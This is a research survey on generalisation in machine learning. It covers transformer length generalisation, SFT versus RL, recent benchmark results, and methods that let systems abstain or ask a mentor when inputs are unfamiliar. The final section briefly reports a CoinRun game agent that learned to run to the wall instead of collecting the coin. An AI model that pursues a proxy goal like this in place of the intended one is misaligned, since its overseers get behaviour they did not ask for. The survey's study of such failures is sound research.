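Symmetry gives a guarantee for much the same reason as sparsity does. If a change to the input affects neither the learned rule's output nor the true rule's, it cannot affect whether they agree. For example, if neither output depends on where a cat appears in a photo, the error rate will be the same in training with cats only on the right and in deployment with cats only on the left, provided that the photos are otherwise alike.

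Repetition over time is also a symmetry, since moving forward by one full period changes nothing. Aguilar and colleagues trained three types of network to label the positions in a sequence whose labels repeated every 64, 256 or 512 steps. When the networks received each position as a point on a circle whose period exactly matched that of the labels, their error beyond the trained positions was at most 0.2%. With two standard ways of encoding position, the error there was between 96% and 99.5%, about the same as guessing, although these networks made almost no errors within the trained range. Networks that could adjust the encoding's frequencies did not reliably find the right one.

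Building in a symmetry that the task does not have removes information the network needs. For example, a network that ignores rotation cannot tell a 6 from a 9, however much data it is trained on.

### New combinations of familiar parts

*Compositional generalisation* means handling new combinations of familiar parts, as someone who understands "jump" and "walk twice" also understands "jump twice". It can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose a price depends on the product and the region, and there are 100 products and 10 regions, which makes 1,000 combinations. If each price is the product's base price plus a regional surcharge, 109 well-chosen combinations determine all the others.

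A model that adds up separate effects can be relied on for unseen combinations only if the effects really do add. Two drugs may each be safe alone but dangerous together. If the model trains only on patients who took one drug at a time, it will predict that the combination is safe.

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA²Ms*, tested a milder version of this preference on tables of numbers. Their model adds up smooth curves that each depend on one or two features. They removed a region from the middle of each data set, trained their model and LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees, on the rest, and tested both on the removed region. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Averaged over 22 data sets, LightGBM's R² fell by 0.25 more than the additive model's. Two data sets account for more than half of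 that difference, and the median difference was 0.12. On four data sets the additive model's R² fell further than LightGBM's, in one case by 0.67. Training data surrounded the missing regions, so the test shows how well the models fill gaps, not how they behave outside the training range.

Language models can also combine skills. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) studies models that combine the output scores of several component models. It proves that the combined model does the combined task at a given input length if certain conditions hold for inputs of that length and each component does its own task at that length. It does not prove that ordinary language models meet these conditions on inputs longer than those they trained on.

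### Longer inputs

*Length generalisation* is the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. Researchers have studied it closely in *transformers*, the networks behind most current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (words, digits or other symbols) through a fixed number of layers, where each position receives information from earlier ones. The same weights apply to a sequence of any length, so a transformer can in principle learn a procedure that is correct for all lengths.

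In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count from one number to another. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, a transformer counted almost perfectly in sequences of 100. On other tasks, such as addition and *parity* (deciding whether the number of 1s is odd), transformers had usually failed on inputs longer than those in training.

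To explain the difference, the researchers use RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- a single transformer can do the task at every length;
- a short program does the task in RASP-L, a restricted version of the language that excludes operations transformers find hard to learn;
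- the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

A short program can count by finding the two end points, looking at the last number written, and either stopping or adding one. The training data must also rule out shorter, wrong programs, because a transformer may otherwise learn one of them. For example, if a model must find the largest number in a list and every training list is in ascending order, "copy the last number" is shorter than the right program and fits the training data just as well.

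According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), sorting and finding the most common item also have short programs. Addition, parity and copying a sequence with repeated items have no known short programs. Zhou and colleagues changed the format of the inputs and written intermediate steps so that addition and parity had short programs too, and transformers then generalised to longer inputs. A badly chosen format for the intermediate steps made an easy task harder. Looped transformers instead repeat the same layers more times for harder problems, which provides the loop that standard transformers lack.

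The conjecture predicts results well but does not explain how training finds the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations chaotically, so a short program may exist but be hard to learn.

### How long must the training examples be?

A 2025 proof by Huang and co-authors supports a version of the conjecture. For an idealised learner, transformers generalise to all lengths on exactly those tasks that programs in a related language, C-RASP, can express. The proof shows that some training length is enough but doesn't specify it. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first numerical bounds on this length for some transformers with one or two layers. These transformers generalise once the training sequences are long enough to reproduce what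 happens inside the network on longer ones.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no general formula can give the length of training strings needed to guarantee that a learned program is also correct on longer ones. Two programs may agree on all short strings and differ on a longer one, so the training data must include strings long enough to tell any two candidates apart. The paper constructs programs that accept a string only if the counts of its different symbols solve a given set of equations, such as x · y = z. Such a program accepts at least one string exactly when the equations have a solution in whole numbers. If we could compute the required length, we could test all strings up to that length and find out whether a solution exists. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all equations.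 The result holds even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers, and even if the learner sees every string up to the limit and fits them perfectly.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, and the results for transformers with fixed precision are more favourable. Yang and colleagues prove that training strings of a length exponential in the size of the program are always enough, and that some tasks require them. These are worst-case results, and counting needed only sequences of 50 or 60 numbers.

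The length of the examples can matter more than their number. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit additions, could not add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30 digits led to some success on 60, while adding more examples beyond a certain amount made little difference. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: near a certain length, slightly longer examples are much more likely to contain the information that identifies the right rule, so a few long strings can help more than many short ones.

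*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that transformers trained on short inputs still do not reliably handle much longer ones, even with careful tuning. Its Sudoku experiments avoid this problem by having the model work in segments and summarise its progress after each one. This design keeps each segment about as long as those in training, even when the whole solution is many times longer.

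### Does more data make built-in structure unnecessary?

Many researchers would rather use general architectures and more data. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, methods built on human knowledge helped at first but later lost to general methods that could use more computation. Google researchers provided another example in 2020 with the vision transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. It was slightly less accurate than comparable convolutional networks after training on about a million photos, but matched or beat them after training on 300 million.

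Aguilar and colleagues agree that deep learning overtakes hand-made features in familiar conditions, given enough data, but argue that this doesn't settle what happens outside the training range. There, more data of the same kind may not distinguish between the candidate rules. The addition experiments support them, since neither larger models nor more 15-digit examples were enough. But longer examples did help, and supporters of general methods recommend collecting data from a wider range in this way, which turns extrapolation into interpolation, an easier problem.

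Broad training can also produce preferences, such as TimesFM's tendency to continue curves as sines. Developers can inspect a preference they built in and ask whether it suits the task, but it is harder to find out what a model has learned from billions of examples.

Developers can test a built-in preference on data from just beyond the training range. Aguilar and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between four sets of features for the sine task. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a random part of the training data, picked the right set in 81% of 300 trials. Holding out a strip just beyond the range used for training picked the right set every time. This check requires some data from outside that range, and a rule that works just past the edge may still fail further out.

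## Have language models trained on very broad data escaped the problem?

Large language models learn from a large share of the public web, along with books, code and text made for training. They can handle many requests that their developers never planned for, and there are two possible explanations. The *coverage* reading is that broad training has made most deployment inputs familiar, much as the drawings in CLIP's training data made sketches familiar. The *procedure* reading is that models have learned methods, such as testing a guess or splitting a problem into cases, that also work on unfamiliar inputs. The evidence so far suggests that both are true of the same model on different tasks.

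If language models succeed because their training data covers most of what they are asked, their accuracy should fall as inputs become less like that data, whereas if they have learned general procedures, it should depend mostly on how hard the task is. Researchers can't check this directly for the leading models because the training data are secret. Instead, they train their own models on known data, fine-tune an existing model on a narrow task and then change a rule, alter details in well-known questions, or pose problems whose answers did not exist when the model was trained.

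### Small models with known training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch in DataAlchemy, an artificial setting with two basic operations on strings of letters. Substitution replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. Rotation moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. A task applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. Such written steps are called a *chain of thought*. The table shows how often both the steps and the answer were right.

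| Change from training | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Familiar operations in a new combination | 0.01% |
| One familiar and one new operation | 0% |
| Only a new operation | 0% |
| Strings of 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters instead of 4 | 0% |

When the length changed, the models tended to add or drop letters to return to four letters. Results were similar for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters.

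One test produced a clear case of accidental generalisation. Models that had only practised substituting a word's letters and then rotating them were told to do the two operations in the opposite order. They got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. Told to rotate APPLE first, such a model writes NCCYR instead of PPLEA, then reaches the correct answer, CCYRN. It still substitutes first, and its answer is right only because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When the researchers replaced substitution with an operation for which order does matter, the models got no answers right.

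Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same kinds of task they had given small models and saw similar trends, which partly answers the objection that small models may not represent large ones. The training data was still narrow, however. It contained at most three combinations of operations, and only one string length in the length test, so the rule "always write four letters" fitted every example in that test. Theory suggests that transformers need varied examples to rule out such rules. The study shows that writing out steps does not make up for narrow data, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that has seen thousands of operations. The models quickly learned a new combination when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, so they needed very little extra variety in this case.

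### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

Developers usually train a language model further after its broad initial training. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), it produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. Both methods started from a model that had already had some SFT. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the rule. In a street navigation task, the commands were compass directions in training and turns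 such as "left" in the test. Other tests changed the colour of the cards or the city.

| What changed | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text only | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, with images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Commands, text only | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Commands, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
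| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Every score fell after SFT and rose after RL. But with new card values the RL-trained model still failed about 85% of the time, so "generalises" overstates the result. RL also needed some SFT first. Without it, every RL run failed because the original model did not follow instructions well enough to earn rewards. Nor could RL make up for too much SFT.

Later work suggests that the training data explain much of the difference. If a king counts as 10 in every training prompt, a model can ignore the rule and still get every example right. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) removed this shortcut by varying the instructions, both in the card game and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. SFT then worked well with new instructions. Adding written reasoning steps helped with harder problems, such as five cards instead of four, and SFT with both changes matched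 or beat RL. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* points out that Chu and colleagues had trained without long chains of thought, and that many other comparisons measured whether a model kept its old abilities, not whether it gained new ones.

RL and SFT also differed in the amount of data used. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used eight attempts per problem for RL, while SFT normally used one correct solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the model's average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one solution per problem raised it less. SFT did about as well as RL when it used as many attempts, including wrong ones. Training on a mixture of 90% solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model gave better results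 than RL.

This result doesn't make RL unnecessary, since most of the best SFT data came from a model that RL had already improved. Some of the original gap may have little to do with reasoning. After SFT on the larger model's solutions, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would score around 10%, so many answers were probably in a format the grading software could not read.

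Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested the effect of varied training data while holding the amount fixed. From one pool of correct puzzle solutions, they selected one set whose reasoning followed many different routes and another whose reasoning followed similar routes. They fine-tuned a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set, then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning. On types of puzzle missing from the fine-tuning data, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher for the copy trained on varied routes. Over the whole test, that copy solved 1,133 problems that the other missed, and missed 53 that the other solved.

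Their explanation is that varied solutions give RL more to learn from. This type of RL compares several attempts at one problem, and it learns nothing from the rewards if all the attempts succeed or all fail. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

Suppose two models each make eight attempts per problem and are right half the time. If one always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest, it never gets a mix of right and wrong answers on a problem, whereas a model with an even chance on every problem gets mixed results on 99% of them. The researchers measured this before RL on 64 mathematics problems, and the model trained on varied routes had mixed results on 35, compared with 30 for the other model. That fits the explanation, but a difference of five problems is weak evidence.

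The RL stage included the puzzle types missing from SFT, so the 16.9 points measure how well SFT prepares a model for RL, not how well it performs on entirely new tasks. Problems harder than any in either training stage are a better test, and varied routes also helped on those.

The dispute is unresolved. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists studies on both sides and reports that some methods seemed to beat plain SFT followed by RL only because of bugs in the training software. Still, variety in training repeatedly appears to be the deciding factor. This supports a modified coverage reading, in which training has to cover a range of instructions and methods, but the problems can be new.

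### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

These experiments used models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The strict score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, so all sixteen answers must be correct.

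The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their strict scores averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual scores are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. They cluster much less by family, since failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few problems. The models therefore seem to have the necessary skill, but some details of a question can stop them from using it.

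Some of the errors look like gaps in training coverage. In about 8% of the wrong answers, a model either accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle after the researchers had changed a key condition. Misread images were much more common, at 73%. Additional reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. It raised the strict score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

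The exam doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary requests, because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People got 91% of the original questions right on one try, so they aren't perfectly reliable either, and nobody tested them on repeats or variants. The researchers also didn't measure how closely each variant resembled the models' training data, so we don't know whether the variants that caused errors were the less familiar ones.

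### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models on tasks meant to be unfamiliar. A model plays small abstract games without being told the rules or the goal, and is scored by how few actions it needs compared with people. People could solve all the games, but the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026.

By July, the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.78%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Part of the problem was the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. Zeng and colleagues went further.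 Their harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With this harness, two Claude models together scored about 99% on the public games without any change to their weights.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard harness passes on only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the adapted harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

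These scores are good evidence for the procedure reading. ARC Prize keeps the games in its main test hidden, so a model cannot just recall a solution. ARC Prize also observed GPT-6 Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact logical rules, and the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the public games have been available since March, and developers may have trained later models on them or on imitations. If so, the hidden games would be new examples of a familiar kind. The results with unchanged weights suggest that such training is not the whole explanation, although Zeng and colleagues used the public games, which they could study.

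The gap of about 30 points between the two harnesses also matters for deployment, because a company that runs the model in software that discards its reasoning cannot count on the higher score. The weights were identical in both runs, a point that The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises about the earlier model.

Developers can also train a model specifically to learn during deployment. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, used a game in which an agent uses four buttons to cross a frozen lake. Each new environment assigns the buttons to directions at random. RL raised the success rate on a first attempt only from 18% to 45%, because the agent cannot know in advance what the buttons do. On the fourth task in the same environment, when the agent could use its own notes, success rose from 28% to 76%. This requires a procedure for finding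 out what the buttons do, since knowing the layouts of past environments would not be enough. Chen and colleagues saw signs that this ability carries over to other types of task. The procedure still relies on one similarity between tasks in the same environment, that the buttons keep their meaning.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest evidence that language models do more than recall their training data comes from mathematics. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that if no single link in a network is the only connection between two parts of it, then some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Kelly and colleagues cite a version of the proof in the proof-checking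 language Lean.

No training set could have contained these proofs, because nobody had found them. The models must have combined or extended what they had learned to solve new problems. The individual techniques may still have appeared in the training data, and developers train models more heavily on mathematics than on most other subjects. The proofs therefore show that models can generalise well beyond their training examples in mathematics, but not that they can do so equally well in subjects with less training data.

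They also provide little evidence about reliability. One correct proof settles a conjecture, however many attempts failed first, whereas *Humanity's First Exam* counts a single mistake in sixteen answers as a failure. A proof checker makes failed attempts acceptable because it rejects wrong proofs, whatever led the model to them. Success that depends on such a check is not accidental, even if nobody knows why the model found the right idea. Few other tasks have such a strict check.

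### Robots in unfamiliar kitchens

In *RoboQuest*, Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, as controllers for a robot in simulated kitchens. The models were not trained on the tasks, each of which hides information the robot needs, such as which cupboard contains an object or what is written on the label under a mug. The robot must decide when it has finished and press a button, and one wrong item means failure. The best model succeeded in 24% of 500 attempts. A smaller robot-control model almost never succeeded, despite training on 5,000 demonstrations of the same tasks in kitchens with different styles.

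The smaller model has no memory, which seriously handicaps it in a search, so its failure does not show that the new kitchens were the problem. The 24% is also hard to interpret by itself, because the researchers did not test the leading models on familiar versions of the same tasks. But they did give three of these models the hidden information and test each physical skill separately, and the strongest could do most of what the tasks required. General training had therefore given them usable control of an unfamiliar robot. Most of their failures came from poor exploration and decisions. They often stopped searching and committed to an answer before seeing the evidence they needed.

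## Can a system recognise unfamiliar inputs and hold back?

The models that stopped searching too early in the simulated kitchens could have kept looking for evidence that was there, but sometimes there is no evidence to find. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter that only ever held mugs and ingredients, and is then deployed where the counter also holds a vase. Breaking the vase could be bad, harmless or even desirable, and nothing in the robot's training shows which. Greater skill would help the robot avoid the vase or break it, but wouldn't help it decide which to do.

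Developers could add vases to the training data, but not every object that might stand on a counter. The alternative is *abstention*, which means declining to answer or act, or asking for help, instead of giving an unreliable output. The hard part is choosing when to abstain, since a system that always abstains makes no mistakes but is useless.

### Rejecting single inputs

Classifiers that can decline to answer go back to work on character recognition in 1957, but nearly all the theory assumed that training and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved the first guarantee for arbitrary deployment inputs, even ones that an adversary chooses. Their learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from deployment. It returns a classifier h and a set of inputs on which to use it. The guarantee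 limits two rates:

- the error rate, which is the share of deployment inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong;
- the rejection rate, which is the share of new inputs from the *training* distribution that the system rejects.

The second rate refers to training conditions because no general limit is possible for deployment. If all the deployment inputs are unlike the training data, a careful system should reject them all.

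Suppose a vaccine stays good within some range of storage temperatures, and the learner has to find that range. In the training data, vials stored at 3, 4 and 6 degrees stayed good, and vials stored at 0 and 10 degrees spoiled. Every range that fits these data includes 3 to 6 degrees and excludes temperatures of 0 or below and 10 or above. The learner can therefore avoid all mistakes by declining to predict only for temperatures between 0 and 3 degrees and between 6 and 10 degrees.

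If all the training vials had spoiled, the right range could lie in any gap between the training temperatures, and rejecting every gap would mean rejecting nearly everything. Instead, the learner uses the unlabelled inputs to count the deployment vials in each gap. It rejects any gap that contains more than, say, five and answers "spoiled" everywhere else. The right range must fit inside one gap, so the learner makes at most five mistakes.

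The general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples in the ordinary way.
2. Look for another candidate that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs.
3. If there is one, reject all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeat step 2 with the inputs that remain.
4. If there is none, stop and use h on the remaining inputs.

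Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. At the end, the remaining inputs on which h is wrong make up at most a fraction ε of the deployment inputs. Otherwise step 2 would have found the true rule, which is a candidate because it fits the training data. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it will rarely reject new inputs from the training distribution, by an argument like the one behind the classic guarantee.

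In the red-pixel example, Rejectron rejects all photos with a yellow pixel, because the classifiers "cat" and "cat XOR pixel colour" give those photos different labels. The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation don't rule out this approach, because they apply only to learners that must label every input.

With n labelled training examples, n unlabelled deployment inputs and candidates of VC dimension d, the error rate is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate at most ε*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

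ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n.

If d is 10, n is a million and δ is 1%, the error rate is at most 6.8% and the rejection rate at most 3.4%. Halving these limits takes roughly four times as many examples, whereas halving the limit in the classic guarantee takes only about twice as many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in general, no learner can avoid needing these extra examples.

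The guarantee still assumes that the right answer for any given input is the same in training and deployment, and that one candidate is right about all inputs. If the best candidate errs on 2% of inputs in both training and deployment, no learner can guarantee that both rates are below 5%.

The researchers tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained the classifier on lower-case letters, but half of the deployment images were capitals. A second classifier learned to tell training images from deployment images, and the system rejected any image that clearly looked like it came from deployment. The system made few errors on the images it accepted, and most of the images it rejected were capitals.

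In another test, half of the images were near-copies of a few letters that the classifier got wrong. SelectiveNet, an existing method that chooses what to reject without using deployment data, had done very well with the capitals but accepted and misread many of these copies. The copies look normal individually and are suspicious only because there are so many of them.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

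Rejectron repeatedly has to find the candidate with the fewest errors, which can take impractically long even for simple kinds of rule. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the problem easier by letting the learner reject the deployment data as a whole. The learner compares labelled training data with unlabelled deployment data, then either returns a classifier or reports a shift. It must have two properties:

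- *soundness*: if it returns a classifier, the classifier's deployment error is very probably at most ε;
- *completeness*: if the inputs have the same distribution in training and deployment, it very probably returns a classifier.

Their main method uses *moments*, which are averages of products of features, such as the average of age squared or of age times blood pressure. The learner first compares the moments of the deployment and training inputs, for products of up to k features. If any differ noticeably, it reports a shift. Otherwise it fits the best polynomial of degree k to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as its yes-or-no answer.

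This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree in training also nearly agree in deployment. The proof requires the true rule to lie between two polynomials of low degree that are close together on the training distribution. The number of moments to check rises steeply with the degree. With 100 features, it is about 5,000 for k = 2 and 4.6 million for k = 4.

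Another method works for some *halfspaces*, which are rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary. If the learner can locate the boundary precisely from the training data, only inputs close to it are in doubt, so the learner checks that few deployment inputs fall there.

The learner needs no assumption about the deployment inputs, but it cannot detect a change in the right answers. If no candidate is right in both training and deployment, the limit on the learner's error rises in proportion to λ, which in domain adaptation theory is the lowest combined error that any candidate achieves across the two. Klivans and colleagues show that this increase is unavoidable.

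Completeness is also a weak requirement, since it applies only if there is no shift at all. According to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), the original algorithms could reject a deployment because of a minuscule shift. The paper gives versions that must accept small shifts. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) develops tests that also accept some larger shifts if they are harmless. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks, provided extreme values are rare enough in the training data.

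### Learning from mistakes as they happen

In both of these approaches, learning ends before the system gives its first answer, whereas in *online learning* it continues as the system answers. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the system receives the right answer after giving its own. *Regret* is the number of mistakes the system makes minus the number the best candidate rule would have made on the same inputs.

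Suppose there are a million candidates and one of them is always right. The system can answer by majority vote among the candidates that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates drop out, so the system can make at most 19 mistakes, however long it runs. This limit holds even if the inputs don't come from a fixed distribution or an adversary chooses them.

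For infinite lists of candidates, the number of mistakes depends on a quantity called the *Littlestone dimension*, which can be infinite even for very simple rules. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) mentions thresholds as an example. If the rule is "tasty if softer than some threshold", an adversary can always present a papaya from the middle of the range still in doubt and declare the system's answer wrong. Learning becomes possible again if the adversary has to draw each papaya at random from a distribution that is not too concentrated in one place.

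A limit on regret does not restrict when mistakes happen or how much harm they do. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, makes this point about online training of AI systems, where the limit covers the average case and single errors can still occur. The nineteenth mistake might come after years without an error, when the last two candidates first give different answers to an unusual input. A mistake like this is acceptable in a spam filter but not in a surgical robot.

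### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to none. It cannot choose again after learning which is which. Plaut calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent that learns only by trial and error cannot solve it, but an agent that can ask someone might.

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, an agent faces one situation in each of T rounds. Each time, it can act by itself or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. Its score is the probability of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. Small risks add up, so a 0.1% risk per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

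Besides a mentor who is always available, the model needs two assumptions. One is that the mentor follows some policy from a known list, and that the list is simple enough for ordinary online learning. The other is *local generalisation*, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in situation x, and let π(x) be the mentor's action there. Then for some constant L,

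|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

The algorithm gives every policy on the list a weight and does the following in each round:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor, and reduce the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. Choose a policy, usually at random in proportion to the weights, and see what action it proposes.
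3. Find the most similar earlier situation, among those stored in step 4, in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If even that situation is too different, ask the mentor, follow the advice and store the case. Otherwise take the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor, and the similarity check limits the harm from those differences, because the agent acts alone only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation. As T grows, the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question both fall to zero, so the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor.

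How quickly this happens depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit on regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the limit on the share of questions like T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table shows how many times longer the agent must run to halve each limit.

| Features | To halve the regret | To halve the share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 64 times |
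| 2 | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| 10 | 2 million times | 4 trillion times |

These are worst-case limits, and an agent may do much better in practice. But for inputs as complex as camera images, the theorem shows only what is possible in principle.

The assumptions are hard to weaken. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the list of policies can be arbitrarily complex, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

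Local generalisation also depends on how the agent measures similarity. If the risk of cancer jumps at exactly 3 mm, spots of 2.9 mm and 3.1 mm are close in size but differ sharply in risk. Plaut concedes that it is unrealistic to expect an agent to compute similarity perfectly.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn a reward, in an environment where some actions have permanent effects and nobody can reset the agent. The agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor a question again fall to zero.

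If no mentor is available, an agent may still have a fallback action that is safe but earns no reward. Plaut describes an algorithm by Liaw and Plaut (2026) that limits how far from its training conditions such an agent may explore, with a wider limit the longer the agent is due to run. The agent always uses the fallback beyond this limit. Within it, the agent uses the fallback only when it has enough evidence that acting in that kind of situation turns out badly. The proof assumes that rewards change gradually with distance from the training conditions, and that situations are drawn independently from one distribution.

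An agent can also stop partway through a task. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) adapted Rejectron to agents that imitate an expert. For example, a driving system might have full recordings from one city, including the steering, but only dashcam footage from another. Their algorithm chooses one policy that fits all the full recordings and uses the footage to select a few others that also fit those recordings. The system follows the first policy until one of the others would act differently, then stops.

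The number of comparison policies depends on how much error developers will tolerate, not on the length of the trip. But the guarantee covers only losses before the system stops, so it assumes that stopping is safe. That is reasonable for a car that can pull over but not for an aircraft in flight.

### Detecting the unfamiliar in practice

Developers usually rely on *out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors*, which score how unusual each input is. As *Know When to Abstain* (2025) explains, a system can then abstain whenever the score passes a threshold.

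A system should abstain on some unusual inputs but not others. A classifier of cats and dogs should still recognise a dog in a raincoat, but it should reject a fox, which is neither. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) argue that models need to handle both cases, and note that there is still no established best practice for detecting shifts in complex data.

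The opposite problem arises when an input looks ordinary but the right response is unclear. Plaut and co-authors tested several detectors on an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which it had learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of collecting the coin. The agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Two established types of detector did no better than asking for help at random. One was an ensemble of networks, and the other was SVDD, which draws a boundary around the training data.

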